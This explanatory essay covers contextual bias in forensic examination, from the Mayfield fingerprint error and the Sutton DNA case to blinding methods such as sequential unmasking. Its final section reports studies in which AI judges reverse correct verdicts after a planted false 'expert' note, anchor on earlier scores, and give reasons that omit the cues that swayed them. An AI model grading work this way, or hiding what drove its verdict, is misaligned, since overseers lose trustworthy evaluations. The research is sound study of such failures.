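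Curley and colleagues showed 195 people short videos resembling security camera footage and asked whether a face belonged to the person in each video. Before some answers, participants read a statement that the face did or did not match. When the face did match, a statement saying so made them more accurate, more confident and faster. People who were better at recognising faces were no less susceptible to the statements. However, only one participant scored highly enough to count as a "super-recogniser", the kind of person some police forces recruit for this work, so the experiment provides little evidence about how such people would respond.

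The order in which software lists its results can also influence an examiner. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the candidates from fingerprint database searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often called it a match, whether or not it was. List order probably did not cause Green's mistake, since Mayfield's print was fourth on his list.

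### Bias cascade and bias snowball

Each of these experiments tests how information affects one person's judgment. In a real case, that information can pass through several people. In *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (2017), Dror, Morgan and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens.

In a **bias cascade**, information travels from one stage of an investigation to the next. Suppose an eyewitness identifies a suspect, and the police tell the DNA analyst, then the fingerprint examiner and the firearms examiner. The identification may bias all three, although none of them hears what the others concluded.

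In a **bias snowball**, each examiner also learns the earlier examiners' results, and each biased result helps bias the next examiner. The DNA analyst knows X and reaches result A. The fingerprint examiner knows X and A, and reaches result B. The firearms examiner then knows X, A and B. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, adds that later stages of a case can also influence earlier ones, as when a prosecutor asks an expert to reconsider a report so that it better fits the rest of the case.

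Some invented numbers show how much harm this could do. Suppose the eyewitness has picked an innocent man. Examiners always recognise a true match, but they wrongly report a match 5% of the time when they know nothing about the case. Hearing about the eyewitness raises that to 20%, and each earlier match they hear about adds another 20 percentage points.

| What the examiners know | Chance of a false match, in order | Chance that all three are wrong | Combined likelihood ratio |
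|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the case | 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.0125% | 8,000 |
| The eyewitness's choice (cascade) | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.8% | 125 |
| The eyewitness's choice and earlier results (snowball) | 20%, 40%, 60% | 4.8% | 21 |

The court hears three matches in every row. If it assumes that the examiners knew nothing else about the case when they actually worked in a snowball, it overstates the strength of their evidence by a factor of nearly 400. It will also hear from the eyewitness directly and so count that identification twice, which Dror calls double counting. The same can happen with a confession.

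The cascade is easier to correct than a snowball. In this example, the three results are independent given both the truth and the eyewitness's choice, so a court that knew what the examiners had heard could use the 20% error rate for each. For a snowball, the court would also need to know the order in which the examiners worked and which results each had seen.

The Mayfield identification resembled a snowball even though Green started without biasing information. Massey knew Green's conclusion, Wieners knew both of theirs, and by the time the Spanish police objected, the laboratory also knew what agents had found while following up its match. It is harder to say how often such snowballs form or how much they grow because, as Dror notes, researchers have mostly studied each part of the justice system separately. The evidence for individual steps is therefore better than the evidence for whole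 snowballs.

Dror uses these patterns to criticise a common reading of the **Swiss cheese model**, which accident investigators use to picture defence in depth. Each safeguard is a slice, and an accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. This should be rare, but only if the slices do not influence each other. In a court case, police, forensic scientists and prosecutors are supposed to be separate slices, so that a laboratory can refute a mistaken police theory. A cascade lines up their holes by giving them all the same bias. In Dror's version, a snowball also strengthens the error at each slice, until it can break through even where there is no matching hole.

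### When the second examiner knows the answer

A second examiner is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose the second examiner confirms every correct match and, when they don't know the first examiner's answer, also confirms 20% of false ones. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 5. If knowing the first answer leads them to confirm 90% of false matches, the ratio drops to about 1.1, and their agreement adds almost no evidence.

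Such a verifier may still be right most of the time. If the first examiner is right 99% of the time, a verifier who simply copies the result will be too, but will add no evidence. In the experiment by Curley and colleagues, a correct statement improved people's accuracy, but only by passing on information someone else already had.

FBI examiners told the Inspector General that verifiers very rarely declined to confirm an identification. Wieners could not recall having to settle any disagreements since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been so careful that there was little to catch, but the Inspector General also considered it possible that verification was not working as a serious check. Agreement on ordinary cases cannot show which explanation is right, because the true answers are usually unknown. A laboratory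 could find out by giving verifiers some false matches and counting how many they reject.

For some cases, including those with only one identification, the FBI laboratory later began having the verifying examiner work without knowing the first result, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*.

On 18 April 2024, an Oregon judge in a Multnomah County case involving firearms evidence barred prosecutors from telling the jury that a second examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the verifier had known those conclusions before starting. The ruling, which Dror quotes, found "reasons to question the value of the verifier's conclusion". A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, but the judge was right to consider how much the verification added. Even a competent and honest verifier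 who already knows the first examiner's conclusions may give the jury no good reason to count a second opinion.

### Objections to the research

In *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Curley, Munro and colleagues argue that the experiments do not yet justify firm conclusions about everyday forensic work. The study that used the Madrid story had five participants and no control group, so it cannot show how many experts would have changed their minds without the story. Drawing on Cooper and Meterko's review, they add that some researchers used statistical tests that their samples were too small to support, and that none explained how they randomised participants. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

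Defenders can reply that studies in 14 disciplines point the same way, so the case does not rest on one small study. This answers the complaint about sample size better than the complaint about methods. If many of the studies share a flaw, such as participants guessing the purpose, their agreement is not fully independent. The 2025 face recognition experiments were larger and randomised the information people saw, but they tested members of the public, so they leave open how professionals would behave. The studies of professionals are mostly smaller.

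Critics also object that researchers choose ambiguous evidence, where almost anything might change an examiner's conclusion. Dror and Hampikian agree that context has most influence on hard comparisons and much less on clear ones. So a figure like 17% cannot be an estimate of how often context changes results in ordinary casework, where many comparisons may be easy. But hard comparisons are also the ones that most need a second opinion, and the Madrid print was one of them.

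How examiners perform in their everyday work is less clear. Curley and colleagues report that most studies have measured accuracy in a test rather than under normal working conditions, with the usual tools and procedures. Dror's fingerprint studies come closer to those conditions than most, because the experts examined prints from their own cases, and in the Madrid study they could use their usual facilities. Examiners do receive biasing information in practice. Dror reports that more than 40% of requests for fingerprint examination mention the suspect's criminal history, but how often such information changes the result is unknown.

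Curley and colleagues also object that biased judgments are not always wrong. Context may lead an examiner to the right answer, as the matching statements did in the face recognition experiment. But the problem of double counting remains, and it would arise in the Georgia case even if the original analysts were right about the suspect.

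## Should an examiner use everything that is known?

If most confessions are true, an examiner who leans towards a match after hearing that a suspect has confessed will usually be leaning towards the truth. In *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (2011), Thompson, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, accepts this but argues that such an examiner can be right more often and still leave the court worse informed. He calls this the criminalist's paradox.

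### The criminalist's paradox

Thompson imagines an examiner comparing a suspect's fingerprint with a smudged print from a crime scene. The prints share several features but differ in places, and the examiner can't decide whether they match. Then the examiner learns that the suspect has admitted touching the object the smudged print came from, and reports a match.

Invented figures can illustrate the effect on the evidence. Suppose that, before any evidence, a suspect is as likely as not to have left the print, and that suspects who left it are 20 times as likely to confess as those who did not (a likelihood ratio of 20). Then among 2,100 suspects who have confessed, 2,000 left the print and 100 did not. A blind examiner, who does not know about the confession, reports a match for 90% of suspects who left the print and 1% of those who did not. An informed examiner, who knows about it, reports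 a match for 98% of the first group and 10% of the second.

| | Blind examiner | Informed examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 1,800 | 1,960 |
| False matches | 1 | 10 |
| All errors, including missed matches | 201 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 98% |
| Likelihood ratio of a match | 90 | 9.8 |
| True odds after a confession and a match | 1,800 to 1 | 196 to 1 |

The informed examiner makes a quarter as many errors but reports ten times as many false matches. A court that doesn't know this examiner knew about the confession will count the confession twice, once directly and once through the examiner's report. It will multiply 20 by 90 and believe the odds are 1,800 to 1, when they are 196 to 1.

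Accuracy is a poor measure of the examiner's contribution because the confession is already a good guide. Someone who never looked at the print and reported a match whenever a suspect confessed would be right 95% of the time. That is more accurate than the blind examiner, but the reports would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

If the court knew the informed examiner's error rates, it could work out the correct odds of 196 to 1, but the match would still be weaker evidence than one from a blind examiner. The extra false matches also implicate people who confessed falsely, who most need the laboratory to contradict their confessions. An informed examiner is more useful when there is no match. Of the suspects this examiner fails to match, 69% did not leave the print, compared with 33% for the blind examiner, because failing to find a match despite a confession is a stronger sign of innocence. The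 paradox therefore applies to matches, which are the results prosecutors rely on.

A match can lose much of its value as evidence even when false matches remain rare. Thompson points out that if knowing about a confession raises the false match rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a match loses 90% of its value, other things being equal.

### The Josiah Sutton case

In October 1998, two men abducted a woman at gunpoint in Houston, Texas, and raped her. Five days later she saw three men in the street and thought she recognised two of them by their hats. Police took them to a station car park, where she said she was positive both were her attackers. One of the two, 16-year-old Josiah Sutton, was about six inches taller and 60 pounds heavier than the men she had described, according to the Innocence Project's *Josiah Sutton*.

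The Houston police laboratory reported that DNA from the rape could have come from Sutton but not from the other suspect, Gregory Adams, whom police released. The woman had been equally sure about both men, so ruling out Adams gave some reason to doubt her identification of Sutton too. But at Sutton's trial, the jury heard an identification and a DNA result that seemed to confirm each other, and he was sentenced to 25 years.

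Thompson, who later reviewed the laboratory's work, found that each piece of evidence had reinforced the other. The analyst knew about the identification before she tested the DNA, which may explain why she overlooked signs that it was not Sutton's. The victim knew about the DNA result when she testified, and it seems to have strengthened her shaky identification.

The DNA evidence was also far weaker than the analyst told the jury. She testified that 1 in 694,000 Black people would have the markers she had found. Thompson calculated that about 1 in 15 Black men in Texas would fit the sample, so the chance that at least one of two randomly chosen men would fit was more than 1 in 8.

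The identification may not have caused the analyst's mistakes, since poor procedures alone could have produced a wrong result. Her laboratory had obtained two different profiles from the victim's own samples, and a later review found similar problems across its work.

A Texas court rejected Sutton's appeal in 2001, partly because he had not seriously challenged the DNA evidence. New DNA tests excluded him in 2003, and a judge ordered his release. Prosecutors would not back an innocence pardon, pointing out that the victim had never taken back her identification, although the new tests contradicted the DNA result that had supported it. The governor pardoned Sutton in 2004. Two years later a database search linked the DNA to another man, who pleaded guilty.

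### The principle of total evidence

Philosophers usually advise people to follow the principle of total evidence, which requires anyone drawing a conclusion to consider all the relevant evidence available. Rudolf Carnap, who helped popularize the principle, defended it by arguing that everyone would think a judge wrong to disregard relevant facts about a defendant's guilt.

Some forensic experts make a similar argument. Curley and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that knowing a DNA result sometimes makes fingerprint examiners more reliable. Kukucka replied that an untrained person could also score respectably by copying the DNA result, but that it would be absurd to call that person a fingerprint expert.

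Thompson argues that the judge or jury has to decide the whole case and so should hear everything, while the examiner supplies one piece of evidence for that decision. He compares the examiner to a specialist who reads a scan for the doctor making the diagnosis. In one study he cites, specialists reading heart ultrasounds reported many more false positives when they knew the patient's history and symptoms.

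Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, argue that the principle itself needs an exception. They describe an examiner with a poor-quality fingerprint and a reliable DNA result from the same print. Using the DNA result would make her conclusion about the print more reliable, so the principle requires her to use it, but the court would then count the DNA twice. They propose that anyone following a well-defined procedure should use only the evidence the procedure is designed to take, or only the evidence relevant to the task. A judge has no such procedure and should still consider everything.

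A defender of the principle can avoid this exception by separating what an examiner believes from what she reports. The examiner could use all the evidence to decide who left the print, but tell the court only how strongly the print itself points to the suspect, as experts do when they give a likelihood ratio. This separation is logically sound.

People often can't tell what has influenced them, so they can't reliably discount its effect. Thompson describes a study in which people judged the quality of four pairs of socks and tended to prefer whichever pair was furthest to the right. They denied that position had affected their choice when asked. An examiner who sincerely tries to disregard a confession can't check whether she has succeeded, which is a good reason to keep it from her.

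### Which facts are relevant to the task?

Blinding an examiner to everything would be a mistake, because some facts help to interpret a print. The National Commission on Forensic Science, an American advisory body, proposed a test for telling these facts apart. Let E be the features of the prints, H the claim that the suspect left the crime-scene print, and I some further information. I is task-relevant if

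P(E | H and I) ≠ P(E | H), or P(E | not H and I) ≠ P(E | not H)

A curved surface can distort a print, so knowing about the surface changes how similar two prints from the same source should look. Knowing about a confession doesn't change this, because a print the suspect left will look the same whether or not he confessed. Thompson (2023) gives other examples in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*. For instance, a handwriting examiner may need to know that the writer was drunk, but not that the police think the suspect is guilty.

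*The relevance principle from a causal perspective* (Gebharter and Sikorski, 2026) shows that this test does not prevent every kind of double counting. Suppose an analyst learns that the suspect's DNA contaminated a sample. This information is task-relevant, so she becomes less confident in the match. If the defence then tells the jury about the contamination, jurors may discount the result a second time, which favours the defendant.

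Gebharter and Sikorski suggest two replacement rules. Under the stricter rule, an examiner may use only information that the court will not have. This prevents double counting, but it could force a DNA analyst to ignore contamination that she understands better than any juror.

The looser rule is for courts that understand how the pieces of evidence are causally connected, which the paper suggests they could learn in a crash course. It lets an examiner use a fact that has no further bearing on guilt once we know whether the suspect was the source. The examiner can therefore consider contamination, which matters only to whether the DNA was the suspect's, but not a motive, which bears on guilt in its own right. The rule also allows a fact that, once known, leaves the examiner's conclusion with no further bearing on guilt.

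The looser rule would also let a fingerprint examiner use a colleague's result on the same print. Gebharter and Sikorski see no harm in this, because the colleague's result would add nothing for a court that already knew who left the print. But a court knows only what an examiner concluded, and examiners make mistakes, so a separate result from a colleague is still useful. In the Mayfield case, the FBI's verifiers knew their colleague's result on the print and repeated his mistake.

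### When examiners lower their standards

A confession may lower how much similarity an examiner requires before reporting a match, without changing what she sees in the print. Thompson's 2023 paper models this with data from a large accuracy study of fingerprint examiners. Prints from the same finger usually look more alike than prints from different fingers, but the two groups overlap, so examiners must choose a threshold. Lowering it produces more true matches and more false ones, but false matches increase by a much larger proportion because they start from a very low rate.

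At the threshold examiners used in the study, a match had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (of the similarity among prints from different fingers) halves the ratio to about 250, and lowering the threshold by about one standard deviation reduces it to 38.7. Lawyers and jurors would not see this change, because the examiner would report a match in the same words each time.

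Thompson then built a simple model of a legal system in which an eyewitness identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The system convicts when the witness and the examiner both identify the suspect. It also convicts half the time when the witness identifies the suspect but the examiner is unsure. With the examiner's strictest thresholds, it convicts 53.2% of guilty suspects and 0.61% of innocent ones. With the loosest, it convicts 76.4% and 8.1%. The system never convicts anyone the witness failed to identify, so examiners who lowered their thresholds only after hearing of an identification would produce the same verdicts as those who lowered them for everyone.

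Whether looser thresholds are worse overall depends on what share of suspects are guilty. Thompson scored a correct verdict as +1, a wrongful acquittal as −1 and a wrongful conviction as −10. The strictest thresholds did best when 10% of suspects were guilty, and the loosest did best when 90% were. The earlier example of 2,100 suspects fits this pattern. The informed examiner finds 160 more true matches but also nine more false ones, which is a net gain even if each false match is ten times as bad as a missed one.

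So using the rest of the case always weakens a match in this model, but it does not always make the legal system worse by this measure. Thompson still opposes it, because examiners know mainly what police and prosecutors tell them and are badly placed to judge how strong a case is. The gain in convictions also harms innocent suspects, whom courts have traditionally protected even when that means acquitting more of the guilty. He argues that an examiner who does adjust her threshold to the case should at least tell the court.

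### Case managers

Thompson's main remedy divides the work between two people. A case manager talks to detectives, helps decide what to collect and test, and gives an analyst the samples and only the facts relevant to the task. The analyst makes the comparison and writes a report without knowing the rest of the case. The manager then takes the report to the investigators and explains what it means.

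One reasonable worry about blinding is that analysts may misunderstand the case. The forensic scientists Inman and Rudin described laboratories that ran useless or even harmful tests for this reason. A manager who knows the case can prevent that, and can also reword suggestive requests. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) gives the example of a form that asks examiners to "match these bullets to this gun".

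But the manager still knows the police theory when choosing what to test, so the choice of samples can favour it. The arrangement also needs a second person with scientific training, whom a small laboratory may not have. In 2011 Thompson wrote that few laboratories had adopted either this model or sequential unmasking, the main alternative. Analysts' notes that he had collected showed how much some of them knew. An analyst in Virginia wrote "Need this case to put S. away", using "S." for the suspect.

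The effect on verdicts is harder to establish. Sikorski and Gebharter report that no one has tested whether task-irrelevant information in the laboratory leads to worse verdicts, and that such a study may be impossible, partly because it is so hard to know which verdicts are correct. They cite a simulation that supports the concern, though its result depends on its assumptions.

### Sequential unmasking

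Sequential unmasking lets one analyst do all the work but controls when she learns each fact. A group that included Thompson proposed it in 2008 for DNA mixtures:

1. The analyst examines the crime-scene sample alone and records the profiles its contributors could have.
2. She learns the profiles of people whose DNA she would expect to find, such as the victim and her husband, and records the profiles that any unknown contributors could have.
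3. Only then does she see the suspect's profile and compare it with her record.

In the Sutton case, the second step would have made the analyst work out the attackers' possible profiles before she looked at Sutton's. This takes little extra effort and no second person. But it suits only tests in which the analyst can list the possible answers in advance, and she still has to make some judgments after she has seen the suspect's profile. If one of his markers is missing from the sample, for example, she has to estimate how likely the test was to miss it, and what she knows about the case may influence her estimate.

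A version called linear sequential unmasking extends the idea to fingerprints and similar evidence. Examiners record the features of the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's. They can make limited changes to their notes afterwards but must document each one, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains. This order guards against the backward reasoning in the Mayfield case. Dror reports that the FBI laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly in response to that error. The method would not have removed the real similarities between the two men's prints.

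The expanded form, LSU-E, covers many kinds of expert judgment. Experts using it discard irrelevant information, start with the evidence itself, and then consider the remaining facts in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant each one is. A pathologist, for instance, would examine a body before reading the dead person's medical history.

These criteria do not always determine the order in which to examine the evidence. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some considered the recording the most accurate evidence, while others feared that the child's visible emotions would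 bias them.

There is also some doubt about whether ordering the facts works. Otgaar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Oberlader and Verschuere whose title states that sequencing "does not protect against contextual bias in criminal risk assessment". Risk assessment differs from comparing prints, but it is the kind of broader judgment that LSU-E is meant for.

### Blind verification

Blind verification keeps the first examiner's conclusion from the second. The Houston Forensic Science Center has used it for some firearms cases since 2015. A manager hides the first examiner's notes and conclusions, and the second examiner repeats the examination. The manager reviews both results before the examiners discuss them. If the two examiners cannot agree, a third analyses the evidence independently.

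*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of the first 40 cases and settled all eight by discussion. This 20% disagreement rate suggests that the second examiners were thinking for themselves, though they knew they were taking part in a blind verification, which may have made them more careful. The rate does not show who was right. Discussion also leaves only one joint conclusion, so a court that hears only that both examiners agree will overestimate the evidence. The court should hear what each examiner concluded before the discussion.

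The main drawback is the extra time, since the second examiner has to repeat the whole examination and a manager has to keep the results apart. Houston's managers choose only about one firearms case a month, according to *Blind testing in firearms*.

Hiding the first examiner's answer from the second seems to make a difference. Scurich and Albright describe a European study of real firearms cases in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner was blind. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status, which suggests that verifiers who know the first answer defer to their seniors. But no one knew the true answers in these cases, so the study could not show that blind verifiers caught more errors.

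In a 2023 test with known answers, none of the four bullets came from the gun in question, yet 22% of examiners reported at least one match. One of these examiners said that a colleague who knew his conclusions had checked them and agreed.

A false exclusion occurs when a fingerprint examiner wrongly decides that two prints came from different people. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that an independent second examination would contradict 81% of false exclusions and repeat the other 19%. The examiners in that part of the study made this error in 8.8% of comparisons of matching prints, so a second examiner would have repeated only about 9% of the errors if they had been unrelated. Even examiners who don't know each other's conclusions therefore share some errors, perhaps because certain prints are hard for everyone.

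## AI judges that are shown an earlier verdict

An AI judge's prompt often includes someone else's opinion of the work it is grading, such as a reviewer's comment, a label from a cheaper first screening, or the score an earlier draft received. A judge that follows this opinion adds little independent evidence, like a fingerprint verifier who knows the first examiner's answer.

### A false note about work the judge could check

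Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether being able to investigate protects a judge from being swayed by an earlier verdict. Each judge had to decide whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps on its own, had completed its task. The judge received a record of what the agent had done, along with tools to run code, query databases, open files or search the web. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

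The roughly 980 pieces of work came from five datasets. SWE-Bench Verified supplied 500 attempts to fix bugs in open-source software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 supplied 112 command-line jobs. The rest came from three parts of AJ-Bench, a benchmark for judges that can use tools, and involved files, databases and claims on the web. Automatic checks established whether each attempt had succeeded.

In the uncued arm of the experiment, each judge assessed an item three times, and the majority verdict counted as its own view. In the cued arm, it assessed the same item three more times with one sentence added to its instructions. That sentence claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict "with confidence". A harmful flip is a correct verdict that became wrong when the sentence was added.

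| Judge | Correct verdicts without a note | Overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

If each dataset counts equally, Opus's rate of harmful flips is 40%. Rates for single datasets ranged from 3%, for Sonnet on the software fixes, to 77%, for Qwen on the database tasks. Qwen's rate is based on only 47 correct verdicts. Opus was the most accurate judge without notes, at 76%. If someone added a note only where it would mislead, Opus would become the least accurate, at 47%, and Sonnet the most accurate, at 67%.

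These counts allow a rough estimate of how strongly a judge's agreement indicates that the first review is correct. Suppose the first reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to Opus's, and Opus never changes its verdict after seeing a review that matches it. Without seeing the reviews, Opus agrees with 76% of correct ones and 24% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.2. If Opus sees the reviews first, it agrees with 92% of correct ones and 53% of wrong ones, and the ratio falls to 1.7. Sonnet's ratio falls less, from 3.0 to 2.5.

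Some of the flips probably happened by chance. A judge can give different verdicts on the same work from one run to the next, and taking the majority of three verdicts removes only part of this variation. In one of the published examples, the judge's verdicts were split two to one before it saw any note.

### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues had three language models compare harmful flips with the same judge's runs without the note. They sorted the flips into three failure modes.

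The most common type of harmful flip among the Claude judges was over-trust, in which the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then gives the opposite verdict. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, whether or not it was shown the note. It passed the work with 99% confidence without the note, but when shown the note it wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, added "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and failed the work. Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful flips by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet.

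The judge hallucinates when it invents a fact or requirement that supports the note. One task required three distinct, non-empty macros (stored sequences of editing commands). The judge confirmed that the agent had written them but lowered the score because two were trivial, although the task did not forbid trivial macros.

In under-investigation, the judge stops searching once it finds something that fits the note. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but analysed a 12-row table of its own. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. After a note claiming that the work was complete, the judge never queried the real tables and gave the work 95.

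The two smaller judges spread their errors more evenly across these modes. Better tools or a longer search might fix under-investigation, but they cannot help a judge that already has the right answer and abandons it.

Three people independently sorted 97 of the flips without seeing the models' labels. By majority, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The models' majority vote matched theirs on 74% of the flips and labelled too many as hallucination. The main finding therefore rests on human labels as well as AI judges' opinions of other AI judges.

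In runs where they investigated for longer, the Claude judges flipped more often and the smaller judges flipped less often. Brown and colleagues did not control how long a judge worked, so this does not show that investigation made the Claude judges more suggestible. A judge may instead keep searching because its findings contradict an expert.

### Which notes had the most effect

To find out why the note influenced Sonnet, Brown and colleagues changed one property at a time. They gave Sonnet failed work, a list of seven or nine possible kinds of fault, and a note claiming that the work had all of them. They then measured the percentage of previously unreported faults that Sonnet reported after seeing the note. A score of 100% would mean that it accepted the whole list.

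| Property of the note | Strongest version | Weakest version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed source | A domain expert, 80% | An earlier AI judge, 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely", 62% | "Possibly", 22% |
| Form | A statement that the faults are present, 65% | A request to verify them, 22% |
| Position | In the judge's instructions, 77% | In five messages scattered through the agent's record, 34% |

A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length, so Sonnet was responding to the claim and the credentials behind it. The kinds of fault had no answer key, so these figures show how much Sonnet's answers changed, not how often they were wrong.

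The difference between a statement and a request suggests an easy precaution. A reviewer who suspects a fault can ask the judge to look for it without saying that it is there. Asking is still not neutral, since a request also raised the number of faults Sonnet reported.

On four of the five datasets in the pass-or-fail experiment, a note that the work had failed also overturned correct verdicts more often than a note that it had succeeded. On the web research tasks, the rates were 53% and 14%. Wrongly approving flawed work is usually the worse error for a safety team, so the overall rates may overstate the danger. But the pattern reversed on the software fixes, the largest dataset, where a note of success overturned 36% of correct failing verdicts.

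Few real reviewers would write as forcefully as the invented expert, so Brown and colleagues also tried a casual remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work. The remark suggested that the work might be incomplete if the judge had passed it, or that it might be complete if the judge had failed it. The casual remark overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note in the same comparison.

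### A random score from an earlier round

Systems that revise a text until it is good enough often keep its earlier scores in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests whether seeing such a score affects the next one. The idea of anchoring comes from psychology. In a classic experiment, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65.

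Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing score. The first version of the prompt gave only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which Kapetanovic and colleagues had drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. The score therefore carried no information about the text, but the judges were not told this.

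The experiment made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, prompt and randomness setting, for a total of 192,000 attempts, of which 185,271 produced usable scores. Adding an earlier score to the prompt lowered the average grade for seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Near the pass mark, even small changes in grade can affect whether a text is accepted. Claude accepted texts 22 percentage points less often, and GPT-4.1 14 percentage points less often. The large number of calls makes these averages precise for the 20 texts tested, but 20 texts are a small sample of what a judge might grade.

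It is less clear whether the earlier score itself caused the change. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and it hardly mattered whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the judge had been moving its grade towards the earlier score, the 1.0 should have lowered the grade more. The judge may instead have reacted to learning that the text had failed before, or to the attempt number. On a summarisation task, however, higher earlier scores did lead to higher grades. The design cannot separate these explanations because the prompt added the score and the attempt number together.

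Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 real messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and a small model had already classified them, getting about half right. GPT-4.1 re-examined the small model's 222 errors. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when it saw the small model's wrong label, a 48% reduction. The researchers also attached a false earlier label to the 219 messages that the small model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the false label on 17 of them, or 10%.

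Hiding the earlier label would not make GPT-4.1's verdicts independent of the small model's. In the same data, when GPT-4.1 saw no label, it agreed with the small model on 76% of the messages the small model had classified correctly and gave the same wrong label on 66% of those it had misclassified. GPT-4.1 was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to agree when the small model was right as when it was wrong. Perhaps certain messages mislead both models. When GPT-4.1 saw the label, it repeated 82% of the small model's errors.

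### Other models' answers

When several models discuss a question, a judge may see the whole discussion as well as the answer it grades. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), four small models answered 1,500 questions, then answered again after reading six simulated replies from other people. When all six replies gave the same wrong answer, the models' support for that answer more than doubled. On one set of questions about common misconceptions, it rose from 14% to 33%.

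The judges then rated the same final answers with and without seeing the six replies. Since the answers had not changed, any difference in ratings had to come from the judge. Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the visible replies were correct and lower ones when they were wrong. On the misconception questions, four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite, and the sixth judge showed little change.

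This complicates the comparison with a false note. If the replies make half the judges on a panel stricter and the other half more lenient, they add errors but may not add agreement. A lower rating beside correct replies also isn't necessarily a bias, since the judge may have used those replies to spot a mistake it would otherwise have missed. Guerra and colleagues measured how ratings changed with the replies, not whether the judge agreed with them, so this explanation remains possible.

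The judges were also poor at the task to begin with. Without an answer key, they rated correct answers 3.9 out of 5 on average and wrong answers 2.3. With the key, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6. The four small judges agreed with one another only weakly, even when they saw no replies.

### Reasons that leave out the cue

In the database example, a developer would have caught this kind of influence by reading the judge's explanation, because the judge openly deferred to the expert. Other experiments suggest that judges rarely acknowledge such influence.

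In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They attached invented labels to the texts, then swapped the labels and asked again. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were reversed. It also preferred texts labelled as an expert's work to texts labelled as coming from an unknown source. Neither judge's reasons ever mentioned the labels; they cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

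A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On average, the judges mentioned the label in 10% of their explanations for factual questions and 2% for creative writing. Swapping the dates on two stories changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first story by 71 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. One exception was Qwen3-235B, which mentioned the writer's education in 76% of its explanations for factual questions.

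Mentioning a label was not good evidence of influence either. Qwen mentioned the writer's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for factual questions, although swapping those labels barely changed its choices. These labels described the writers, not earlier verdicts, and the prompt asked for brief reasons, which left little room for a full explanation. But the result resembles the experiment in which people denied that the position of a pair of socks had affected their choice. Changing a cue and comparing the verdicts is a safer way to test whether it matters than asking the judge.

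### Instructions to ignore the earlier verdict

Brown and colleagues tested four simple countermeasures on Sonnet. With no countermeasure, the expert's note overturned 18% of correct verdicts in this test. The rate in the overall counts was 11%, so the figures below are best compared with one another.

| Countermeasure | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
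| One-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
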